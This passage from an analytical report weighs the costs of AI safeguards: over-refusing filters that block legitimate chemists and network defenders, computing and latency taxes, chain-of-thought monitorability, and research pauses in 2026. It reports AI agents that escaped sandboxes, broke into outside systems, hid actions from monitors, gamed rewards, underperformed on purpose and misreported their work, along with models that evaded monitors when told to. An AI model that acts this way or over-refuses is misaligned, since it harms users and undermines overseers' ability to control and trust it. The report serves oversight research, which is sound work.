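where n is the total, m is the number from each person, and r runs from 0 if one person's results are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With r = 0.2, 300 requests from ten chemists are worth only about 44 independent ones. Three requests each from 100 chemists are worth about 214.

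The report should give the worst-affected group's figures beside the average. In the example above, it would say that the filter blocks 0.05% of all requests, 5% of requests from the affected group, and at least one request in 92% of that group's 50-request sessions. But when many groups are compared, the worst can look bad by luck. If 20 groups all have a true block rate of 2% and each supplies 100 independent requests, the chance that at least one group shows a rate of 5% or more is about 65%. A second sample from the worst group shows whether its rate is really higher.

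The assessor should then find out whether the affected users have another route, such as access for verified professionals, an older model or a competitor's product, and how long it takes to arrange. Users may not be able to get past a refusal by explaining themselves to the model. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that network defenders who said they had authorisation were refused more often than those who didn't.

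### The case for a broad filter

A developer may reply that a broad filter lets it release a model it would otherwise hold back. If a more precise filter would take another six months to build, releasing the model now with a crude one lets most users benefit six months earlier. Chemists whose requests the crude filter blocks can keep using whatever they used before, and may gain from the new model in the rest of their work, so they lose little or nothing compared with a delayed release.

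This is a good argument for accepting the refusals for a time, though blocked users still get less from the product than other customers who pay the same price. It also depends on whether the developer was really prepared to wait and whether the filter refuses far less afterwards, as Anthropic's later classifiers did. An assessor can ask for the developer's original record of the release decision, a date for narrowing the filter, and the block rate for each affected group after every update.

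## Pricing computing, waiting time and lost oversight

A safeguard may lower a score by three points, block one request in 2,000 and add 1% to computing. These figures are in different units, so they can't be added. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike prefers to measure a loss by the extra computing needed to make up for it, which gives some of these figures a common unit. If the safer model needs T% more computing while answering to regain the old score, the tax is T%.

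### From lost points to extra computing

A model can spend more computing on a question by writing several answers and keeping the best, which is called best-of-n. If the safer model always has to write two answers to match the baseline's one, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100%.

Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of its tasks. He works this out as 4 × 10% = 40%, but his definition counts only the extra computing, and the model would have written one of the four answers anyway. The tax is therefore 3 × 10% = 30%. In general,

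tax = share of tasks that need extra answers × (answers per task − 1)

The extra computing needed also depends on how the developer finds the best answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline solves 80% of programming tasks and the safer model 75%, and that a fresh attempt at any task also succeeds 75% of the time. If automatic tests show which programs fail, the developer can retry only those. Gaining 5 successes per 100 tasks then takes about 7 retries, a computing tax of 7%, but each retry makes the user wait. The model could avoid the wait by writing two programs at once, but it would have to do this on 27% of tasks to make the same gain, because nobody knows in advance which programs will fail. Extra answers don't help if there is no way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

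Real attempts are less independent than this. A model that has lost a piece of knowledge will probably fail on every attempt, and no amount of computing will get an answer past a filter that blocks the question. The loss on these tasks can't be expressed as an amount of extra computing, so an assessor should count them separately.

The usual way to give a reasoning model more computing is to let it reason for longer. An assessor can run both versions at several levels of effort and compare how much computing each needs to reach the same score. If the baseline scores 76% with one unit of computing, and the safer model scores 70% with one unit, 74% with two and 78% with four, the safer model needs about three units to match the baseline. The 6-point loss is therefore equivalent to a tax of 200% in computing. Where extra reasoning barely raises the score, making up even one lost point can take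 much more computing.

A filter's added computing multiplies this figure. A model with a 30% tax and a filter that adds 1%, roughly what Anthropic reports for its newer classifiers, uses 1.313 times the baseline's computing (1.30 × 1.01).

### Waiting time

Figures for computing use don't include delay, and one can rise while the other falls. The user waits for both the filter and the model if they run one after the other, but only for the slower of the two if they run at the same time.

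*HE-Guardrail* (2026) gives an example of the second arrangement, in a system that processes encrypted text. It measured no added delay from running three filters alongside a model, because each verdict was ready before the model had finished its 200-token answer. However, one of the filters, Llama Guard, needed extra hardware, occupying a second processor and about 140 gibibytes of its memory. When the filter and the model shared capacity instead, the system could handle only eight requests at a time, down from sixteen.

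That result also assumes that the user receives the whole answer at once. Most chat services show text as the model writes it, so a filter that checks answers must either hold text back or let some of it appear unchecked. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that checks every token before releasing it. The paper calls the filter's delay per token "competitive", which compares it with other filters, but a buyer would also need to know how much delay it adds compared with using no filter.

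For services of this kind, an assessor should measure the wait for the first token and the time per token after that. *LLM Benchmarking Profiles* (2026), which proposes common testing rules but is not an adopted standard, includes both measures and a separate one for the delay that filters add. It would also require testers to declare which layers of a service their figures include.

Most published measurements of delay come from the filters' makers. *SoK* (2025) is the nearest thing to an independent comparison, and it tested 13 filter set-ups with small open models. On harmless requests, several added almost no delay and most of the others added no more than about half a second. GradientCuff and GuardReasoner, which reasons in writing before it decides, were much slower. Filters that could check either the request or the answer took longer on the answer, because they had to wait for the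 model to write it. These results are useful as orders of magnitude, but the hardware and models tested differ too much from those of a large commercial service to predict its delays.

Some of the filters that check requests shortened response times on attacks, because blocking a request takes less time than answering it. An average over all traffic can therefore show no delay even when every ordinary user waits longer. Assessors should compare only requests that are answered both with and without the filter.

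The makers' own figures from 2026 show where else delay can go missing:

- Reasoning makes a filter slower. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 0.664 seconds per request for its reasoning filter and 0.067 for a version without reasoning. It also cites earlier work in which limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the added time from 170.7% to 34.9%.
- Adding up the parts of a filter understates the wait. In one configuration of *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the parts took 38 milliseconds in total, but complete requests took 53 on average. The median was 41, so a minority of slow requests raised the average.
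- A target for most calls can still leave long jobs exposed. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) aims for under 100 milliseconds on 90% of calls, not counting the network or the surrounding application. If slow calls occurred at random, only 12% of jobs with 20 calls would stay under 100 milliseconds on every call.

How much a delay matters depends on the task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers systems that act in a physical or simulated environment, divides the average time per task with a filter by the time without it. By that measure, a half-second delay makes a one-second answer 50% slower but a 30-second answer less than 2% slower. For a robot, the delay per action matters more. A robot that acts ten times a second would manage fewer than seven if a filter added 50 milliseconds to each action.

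### Measuring monitorability

Some choices save computing or time but reduce oversight, and benchmark scores and timing measurements won't show the loss. Developers who rely on reading a model's chain of thought also need to measure its monitorability.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December of that year, introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each, a second model called the monitor sees some of what the tested model produced and tries to identify something about its behaviour. The evaluations are of three types:

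- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few known solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- Outcome tests use behaviour that researchers can verify directly. If a model passes the tests for an impossible programming task, it must have cheated, and the monitor should detect this.

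In the accompanying paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, score the results as

monitorability = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 90% of the real cases and clears 95% of the others scores 0.855. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if a model misbehaves 1% of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

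Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore improve oversight by using more computing to let a model reason for longer.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler test in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A language model grades whether a person could follow the written reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. The test works on existing reasoning and is easy to repeat after each change to a model. But Emmons and colleagues say it is meant to complement, not replace, tests with models that try to avoid detection.

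### The monitorability tax

Larger models do more computing for each token they write, so they can do more reasoning that doesn't appear in the text. To test whether this makes them harder to monitor, OpenAI pre-trained a series of models, using about 100 times as much computing for the largest as for the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It compared their monitorability at equal average scores on a mathematics competition, a set of programming contests and GPQA Diamond.

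A small model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The invented figures below compare these two ways of reaching similar performance.

| Option | Computing per answer | Capability score | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 100 | 70 | 0.60 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 150 | 70 | 0.80 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 150 | 72 | 0.68 |

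The small model needs 50% more computing to keep the score at 70. If the developer will use 150 units of computing either way, choosing the small model lowers capability by 2 points. OpenAI calls both of these a monitorability tax, so an assessor should check which one a claim refers to.

Waiting time may increase more than computing. Suppose the small model is a quarter of the size of the large one and writes 6,000 tokens where the large one writes 1,000. It then uses about 1.5 times as much computing. If the small model writes 120 tokens a second and the large one writes 50, the user waits 50 seconds instead of 20, which is 2.5 times as long.

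OpenAI notes that its comparison ignores waiting time. It also trained each model only once, and one medium-sized model was noticeably off the trend, possibly by chance. The capability tests covered the same fields as the training, so the trade-off could differ on unfamiliar work. The study is good evidence that a developer can gain monitorability through this trade-off, but it doesn't establish how large the trade-off would be for any particular product.

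Developers may be able to regain oversight with less computing. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind the replies, improved detection. A developer could do this only for answers that need closer inspection. If follow-up questions used half as much computing as the original answer and 5% of answers needed them, they would add 2.5% to the computing used. OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and describes the result as preliminary. Giving the monitor more time to reason also helped, especially when it could read the tested model's reasoning. However, no monitor can recover information that the model's output doesn't contain, so more computing can't restore all lost oversight.

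Chance can also affect monitorability scores. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, the score appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the fall to random variation. By then the model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose, and the method was counting ordinary mistakes as cases the monitor should have detected. The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to select questions on which the behaviour really occurs and the rest to calculate the score. An assessor should ask how many real cases a monitorability score is based on.

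### The example of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to the AI publication Transformer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release states that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its monitorability has decreased, so OpenAI did not present the improvement as having no downside.

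OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the full report on the model's safety, includes a test of computer use in simulated workplaces. The tasks have ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. The table gives the share of misaligned outcomes with and without the default confirmation policy, a set of instructions to the model on when to stop and ask for the user's approval.

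| Misaligned outcome | Sol, without policy | Astra, without policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

The fall from 18.8% to 3.4% compares the models themselves. Customers who use the default setting get a smaller but still large improvement, from 8.0% to 3.0%. The confirmation policy also adds waiting time, because work stops until the user replies, and the card's results do not include that time.

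Astra was less monitorable than Sol, even when nobody encouraged it to avoid detection. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI attributes most of this gap to Astra's shorter and less informative reasoning, and the gap narrows when both models write at length. A monitor that had access to everything, as OpenAI's own system does, also generally did worse with Astra, but one that had access only to actions did better. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the company's monitors sometimes failed to catch it.

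The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, and it made no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall.

Short reasoning saves computing and time, so part of what looks like greater efficiency may be a loss of oversight. The same concern applies to changes in a model's design. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that models which reason internally, without words, would limit what observers can see even if nobody trained them to hide anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that safety experts fear Astra's design, which repeats some internal processing, will encourage competitors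 to take the technique further. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, but *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the design and the loss of monitorability are unrelated. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, and outsiders can't settle the question without access to comparable models.

### Better alignment and weaker evidence

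A loss of monitorability also weakens some of the evidence for better alignment. In another test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal programming tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to be due to chance. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this test from the chain of thought, and

number of flags = number of misaligned acts × share the monitor detects

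If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the number of flags can fall without any change in behaviour. Ignoring false alarms, this would explain the whole difference only if the share of misaligned acts the monitor detects were less than half as large for Astra as for Sol. The workplace test is less affected by this problem because it counts outcomes, such as a transaction the user did not authorise.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test. Apollo had only three days for the work, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

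None of this shows that OpenAI made Astra less monitorable by improving its alignment. Astra and Sol differ in many ways, and the two changes may have separate causes. Comparing Astra's monitorability with and without its alignment training would help settle the question.

Anyone who claims that a model is better aligned with no trade-off should therefore report monitorability beside the rate of misbehaviour. They should give separate scores for monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, and both, at the reasoning effort customers normally use as well as at equal lengths. They should also state which alignment tests depend on reading the model's reasoning, and include the price of any monitoring added to compensate for lost monitorability. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools "with significant compute cost", but the overview gives no figure.

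The claim also needs a margin for how much oversight can be lost, set in advance like any other margin. In the system card, OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is, so outsiders cannot check whether the next model stays within it.

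## Measuring delay to research and release

Some claims that safety does not slow AI developers cover only research. The proposal in the Observer piece discussed earlier, for example, would hold back products but not laboratory work. The year 2026 is an unusually good test because OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work for safety reasons and published some of the dates.

### What to record

An assessor can collect records of planned and actual dates, staff moved to safety work, idle computing capacity, and cancelled work, but none of these is the delay itself. Suppose a model needs ten weeks of training while another team spends eight weeks preparing the product. A two-week pause in training would delay the release by two weeks, but the same pause in the product work wouldn't delay it, because that team had two weeks to spare.

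Staff time is the easiest to count. In early April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also left model training temporarily, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed for ten weeks, the work took about 29 engineer-years. That total is a development tax in Leike's sense, but it doesn't measure how late any feature arrived.

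Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions these transfers alongside pauses that followed security incidents in July. The transfers began nearly four months before the company reported those incidents, so an assessor should not count them as part of the response to the incidents.

The cost of idle processors is easy to overstate, because a developer can give them other work. If 10,000 processors costing $2 an hour each stand idle for two weeks, the loss is about $6.7 million. If 80% of them do equally useful work in that time, the loss is about $1.3 million.

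A permanent slowdown attracts less attention than a pause but can cause a longer delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. If the monitored activity makes up half of a training run's computing and the developer has no spare processors, the run takes 10% longer. A run planned for 20 weeks would then be delayed by two weeks, as much as by a two-week pause.

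### The date without the safeguard

The delay that a safeguard causes is

delay = actual date − date without the safeguard

Measuring the delay a safeguard causes requires estimating when the model would have come out without it. The company's planned release date can serve as a starting point, but plans slip for many reasons. If a model comes out six weeks late and the company's earlier models were four weeks late on average, the best simple estimate of the delay from the safeguard is two weeks. If those earlier delays ranged from zero to nine weeks, the two-week difference could easily be due to chance.

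Outsiders often do not even know the original schedule, which they would need to measure a delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the timing of the model's release had been unclear before the slowdown, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how late GPT-6 Astra was when it came out on 3 September.

OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, presents the same problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run was restarted on 28 August, but the company has not published the original schedule. The delay was about four weeks if the run should have been under way on 1 August, but only one week if it was due on 21 August. It is also unclear whether the run had begun before it was delayed, because OpenAI called it "planned" on 18 August and wrote two weeks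 later that it had "restarted" it.

A developer could largely establish how much a safeguard delayed its work by keeping a dated schedule from before the safeguard and recording the reason for every change to it. Comparing its progress with a rival's would help less, since the rival may have paused too. The assessor also has to consider what the developer would have done without the safeguard. If it would have held the model back, as it might without a broad filter, the safeguard brings the release forward.

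### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At the end of that month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in response. The table also includes an earlier freeze at Anthropic and a second pause at OpenAI, after one of its research models reached the internet in September through a configuration error. A training environment is a set of practice tasks and the rules for rewarding the model.

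| What stopped | When | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July breach | Other research and product work |
| OpenAI: its largest reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August, starting date unknown | Smaller training runs |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | Releases of other models |
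| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then called off | Work on a successor, released in November |
| Anthropic: changes to its training environments | About a month from April | Testing and repair of existing environments |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks after the July incidents | Lower-risk training |

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, many Astra workloads had not yet moved to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first, so its other research was probably delayed longer. OpenAI's statement contradicts any general claim that safety work does not slow research.

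The September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. The agents had escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. That restriction could still slow some research, such as tasks that need live websites, but OpenAI has given no estimate of the delay.

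Outsiders have only partly checked OpenAI's repairs to its systems. On 22 October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research described several vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified this.

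Research stopped during the September pause but product releases continued, which is the reverse of what the Observer piece proposes. OpenAI's list of releases shows GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. These models had presumably finished most of their training before the pause, so the pause could still delay a model due months later.

The Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have prevented it. Preventing such a breach requires safeguards inside the lab, which can slow research.

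GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a delayed release because its launch was planned for a specific month, October. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including on honesty. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

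OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after the cancellation. Customers therefore waited anywhere from two or three weeks to nearly two months longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October the earlier model was due. Counting only the days would overstate what they lost, because the model they got was different from the cancelled one and perhaps better, and in the meantime they could use GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI advertised as nearly as capable as Astra.

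Anthropic told Axios that its pauses were meant to give it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which its models work. By 31 August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a new version of the monitoring classifier. The company did not say when it would finish this work or estimate what the work had delayed.

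Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing AI development means giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay, Axios reported. On that view, a developer that prepares early may lose no time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that he doesn't believe AI can be scaled safely and that companies should stop putting their vast computing power into improving models. His proposal would slow development on purpose, so it would be wrong to claim that it causes no delay.

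### Name a decision that the rule changed

A safety rule may cause no delay because it is well designed, or because it never changes what anyone does. To find out which, an assessor can ask the developer to name a decision that the rule changed and say what the company had planned, what it did instead, and when. The change could be a pause, but a company that expects a rule to block its next model may instead start work on security a year earlier, and its budgets and staffing plans should show the earlier start.

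OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, passes this test. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release. It is harder to tell how much of the delay the framework caused, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face breach.

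Anthropic had committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reports that the company rolled back this commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

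Anthropic has not publicly named a training run that the pledge stopped, but the policy did change other decisions. Researchers prioritized the Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. The policy also led the company to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model harder to steal. These claims come from inside the company, but they concern particular projects, and at least the classifiers exist and their drawbacks have been published.

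The company's main reason for weakening the pledge was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers continued and set the pace. Supporters of the change added that the company couldn't meet the policy's highest security standards on the expected timetable without pausing, possibly for years. They also argued that the pledge distorted the company's judgement of risk, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger a pause, and staff therefore felt great pressure to find that it hadn't.

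These are serious reasons, and the last one applies whenever those bound by a rule also decide when it takes effect. An outside body could make that decision, although it would need access to the company's evidence. But the reasons are also evidence against the claim that safety rules do not slow developers, since Anthropic weakened the pledge partly because it expected keeping it to have serious downsides. Anyone who cites the policy as proof that safety and speed are compatible should specify which version they mean, because the later one removed the part most likely to cause delay.

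The pauses that followed in the summer happened under the weaker policy, and Anthropic attributed them to the security incidents, not to any rule. They show that a company may pause without having pledged to. But they came after Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems, whereas the old pledge was meant to make the company stop before an accident.

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes the accord's provisions for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

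The accord has not yet passed the changed-decision test. OpenAI had already begun its second pause and called off GPT-6.1 Astra when the companies signed. It resumed training two days later, citing its own security tests. The claim that the accord has not slowed anyone is therefore plausible, but it is weak evidence that a demanding rule would not slow anyone either. The accord could still pass the test if an auditor finds a fault that makes a company postpone a training run or a release, because the companies could then name a decision that the accord changed.

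In its August post, Anthropic called for something stronger, a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. If every leading developer had to wait for the same safeguards, each would still be delayed, but none would fall behind a rival that skipped them.

### Can a good rule pay for itself?

Economists have debated a similar claim about environmental rules since the 1990s. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that well-designed rules can push companies to find savings they had overlooked, and that these savings sometimes exceed the cost of complying. In one of their examples, a Ciba-Geigy dye plant in New Jersey changed its process to meet new wastewater standards. Its yield rose by 40%, and it saved $740,000 a year.

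Porter and van der Linde limited the claim, now called the Porter hypothesis, to rules that set a goal and leave companies to choose the method. They thought such rules could help because managers have limited information and attention, so profitable improvements can go unnoticed for years.

Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995). They argued that a company can adopt a profitable cleaner process without a rule, and that a collection of success stories doesn't show that such savings are common. They pointed to official estimates that Americans spent roughly $100 billion a year on pollution control and recovered less than 2% of it in savings. They also telephoned managers at several companies that Porter and van der Linde had used as examples. The managers agreed that some rules had paid for themselves but said environmental regulation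 as a whole was a significant net cost.

Later reviews mostly support a more modest version of the hypothesis. In *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013), Ambec, Cohen and colleagues found fairly clear evidence that environmental rules encourage innovation, but mixed evidence on whether they improve a company's overall performance. Dechezleprêtre and Sato, in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), concluded that the rules cause small short-term losses in trade, employment and productivity, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use much energy. The resulting innovation did not appear to earn enough to cover the costs of the rules. Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined 103 studies and found that the most common result was no statistically significant effect. As with benchmarks, such a result does not show that there was no effect.

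The Constitutional Classifiers fit this pattern. Anthropic's policy created pressure for a filter, and further research removed most of the computing the filter added, but the filter still did not save money.

The comparison with pollution has limits. A factory's smoke mostly harms other people, while an escaped AI agent can also halt its developer's own research, so an AI safeguard is more likely than a pollution control to be worthwhile for the company that adopts it. But the environmental studies mostly measure profits, productivity and trade, often over years, and an AI company may care more about reaching customers a few weeks before a rival. There is also not yet a body of studies comparing AI developers under different safety rules. The environmental evidence makes it reasonable to expect safeguards to become cheaper when companies are under pressure to adopt them, but it can't establish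 that a particular AI rule causes no delay.

Some of the benefits also go to outsiders. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. The tool's maintainers have since released corrected versions, which makes Brotli's users safer but does not make up for the 11 days OpenAI lost.

### Delays caused by missing safeguards

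Counting only the time a safeguard takes is the opposite mistake, because missing safeguards also cause delays. Based on tests run after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reported that the safeguards in its commercial products at the time would have prevented it. Without them, the company lost two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models and kept its largest run on hold for longer. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

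A developer sometimes has to test what a model can do without its product safeguards, so OpenAI could not simply have left them all on. It could have put stronger barriers around the test and monitored it more closely. Before the breach, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test that used tools.

The saving in time can be estimated like any other expected benefit:

net delay = time the safeguard takes − fall in the chance of a stoppage × length of the stoppage

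Whether a safeguard delays a project can depend on how risky the project was without it. In an invented example, monitoring adds 3 days to a 100-day project, and a breach would stop work for 30 days. If monitoring lowers the chance of a breach from 20% to 5%, it saves 4.5 days on average, so the project finishes 1.5 days sooner. If it lowers the chance only from 8% to 5%, it saves 0.9 days, so the project finishes 2.1 days later.

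Nobody knows these probabilities well. After a breach, assessors may treat it as having been certain, which overstates the value of every missing safeguard. They also should not attribute the whole pause to the missing safeguard. OpenAI would have had to strengthen its systems at some point anyway, so only the extra time it lost by doing so in an emergency counts.

Anthropic's post gives examples of smaller delays that may have prevented larger ones. In February, the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. During the month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults and reinstated them only after repairing them.

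To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can make a model more dangerous, but it can't measure how many days of stoppage the repairs prevented.

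Some stoppages also happened despite safeguards. Anthropic's incidents became known after its work in the spring, and OpenAI's September escape came after its work in August. When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic suggested that its own guardrails made such a pause less necessary. Twelve days after Axios reported that response, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks.

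## Testing whether the safeguard changes behaviour

A safeguard that does nothing won't reduce performance, so every measurement of performance loss needs a measurement of the safeguard's effect beside it, taken on the same version with the same settings. For a safety rule, the evidence of an effect may be a decision that the company changed because of the rule. For a filter or a change to training, it is a difference in how the product responds to harmful requests.

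A safeguard's reduction in performance and its effect on behaviour can each be low or high. The examples in this table come from the experiments on reasoning models described earlier, in which researchers measured both.

| Cost | Effect | What a developer's report tends to contain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Detailed cost figures, but only a description of what the safeguard is meant to do | Refusal training with most of the model frozen: reasoning 57.8% to 58.0%, safety unchanged at 38.3% |
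| Low | High | Both figures, from the same model with and without the safeguard | Low-rank training on refined examples: reasoning 57.8% to 59.2%, safety 38.3% to 98.7% |
| High | Low | Money spent or requests blocked, with no measured fall in harm | SafeChain on LIMO: reasoning down 8 points, harmful answers 29.5% to 30.5% |
| High | High | A large fall in harm, with the cost given less prominently or for another version | DirectRefusal on s1.1: harmful answers 60.4% to 0.8%, reasoning down 30.9 points |

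If a developer reports only that a safeguard barely reduces performance, readers can't tell whether the safeguard is excellent or worthless. A large loss can also mislead them, because it looks like a sign of protection. For example, a company that says it blocked two million requests last month has shown only that its safeguard restricts use, unless it also reports how many of those requests were harmful.

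### The same model with and without the safeguard

The basic test is to run one model on the same tasks with the safeguard on and then off. Anthropic did this and found that its first classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. An assessor can compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5 in a similar way. The model version, standing instructions and tools have to stay the same, so last year's product is not a suitable baseline, as in tests of capability.

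The product's other safeguards should stay on during the test, because the new one's benefit to a customer is what it adds to them. Suppose a model already refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a filter tested alone catches 95. That score doesn't show how many of the 10 requests the model answers would be caught by the filter. If the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's, only about 0.5 of the 10 will still get through. But if the filter catches all 90 that the model already refuses and only 5 of the others, 5 will still get through.

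The unguarded model must also be able to do the tasks, because a failure that would have happened anyway is not evidence that the safeguard works. For example, if a guarded model completes 4 of 200 harmful tasks, its developer can report that it behaved safely in 98% of them. If the unguarded model completes 40, the safeguard prevented 36 of those 40, or 90%. If the unguarded model also completes 4, the safeguard prevented none, but the developer can still report 98%.

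AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful tasks that take several steps and require tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that its score measures how much of each task a model completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Among the 18 models they compared, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89 out of 1, but one of the lowest scores on the science benchmark GPQA, 30.4%. The safety score doesn't show how often the model refused and how often it tried and failed. Low capability can't fully explain the result, because Mistral-Nemo did even worse on GPQA and had a safety score of only 0.35.

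Choosing tasks that the unguarded model has completed once creates a different error, which can make the safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of completing each of 200 tasks. It would complete about 100 on the first run, but only about 50 of those on a second run, even without the safeguard. A tester who switched the safeguard on for the second run would conclude that it had halved the harm, even if it did nothing. To avoid this, the tester can use one run to choose the tasks, then run the model on them again both with and without the safeguard.

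### A sham filter

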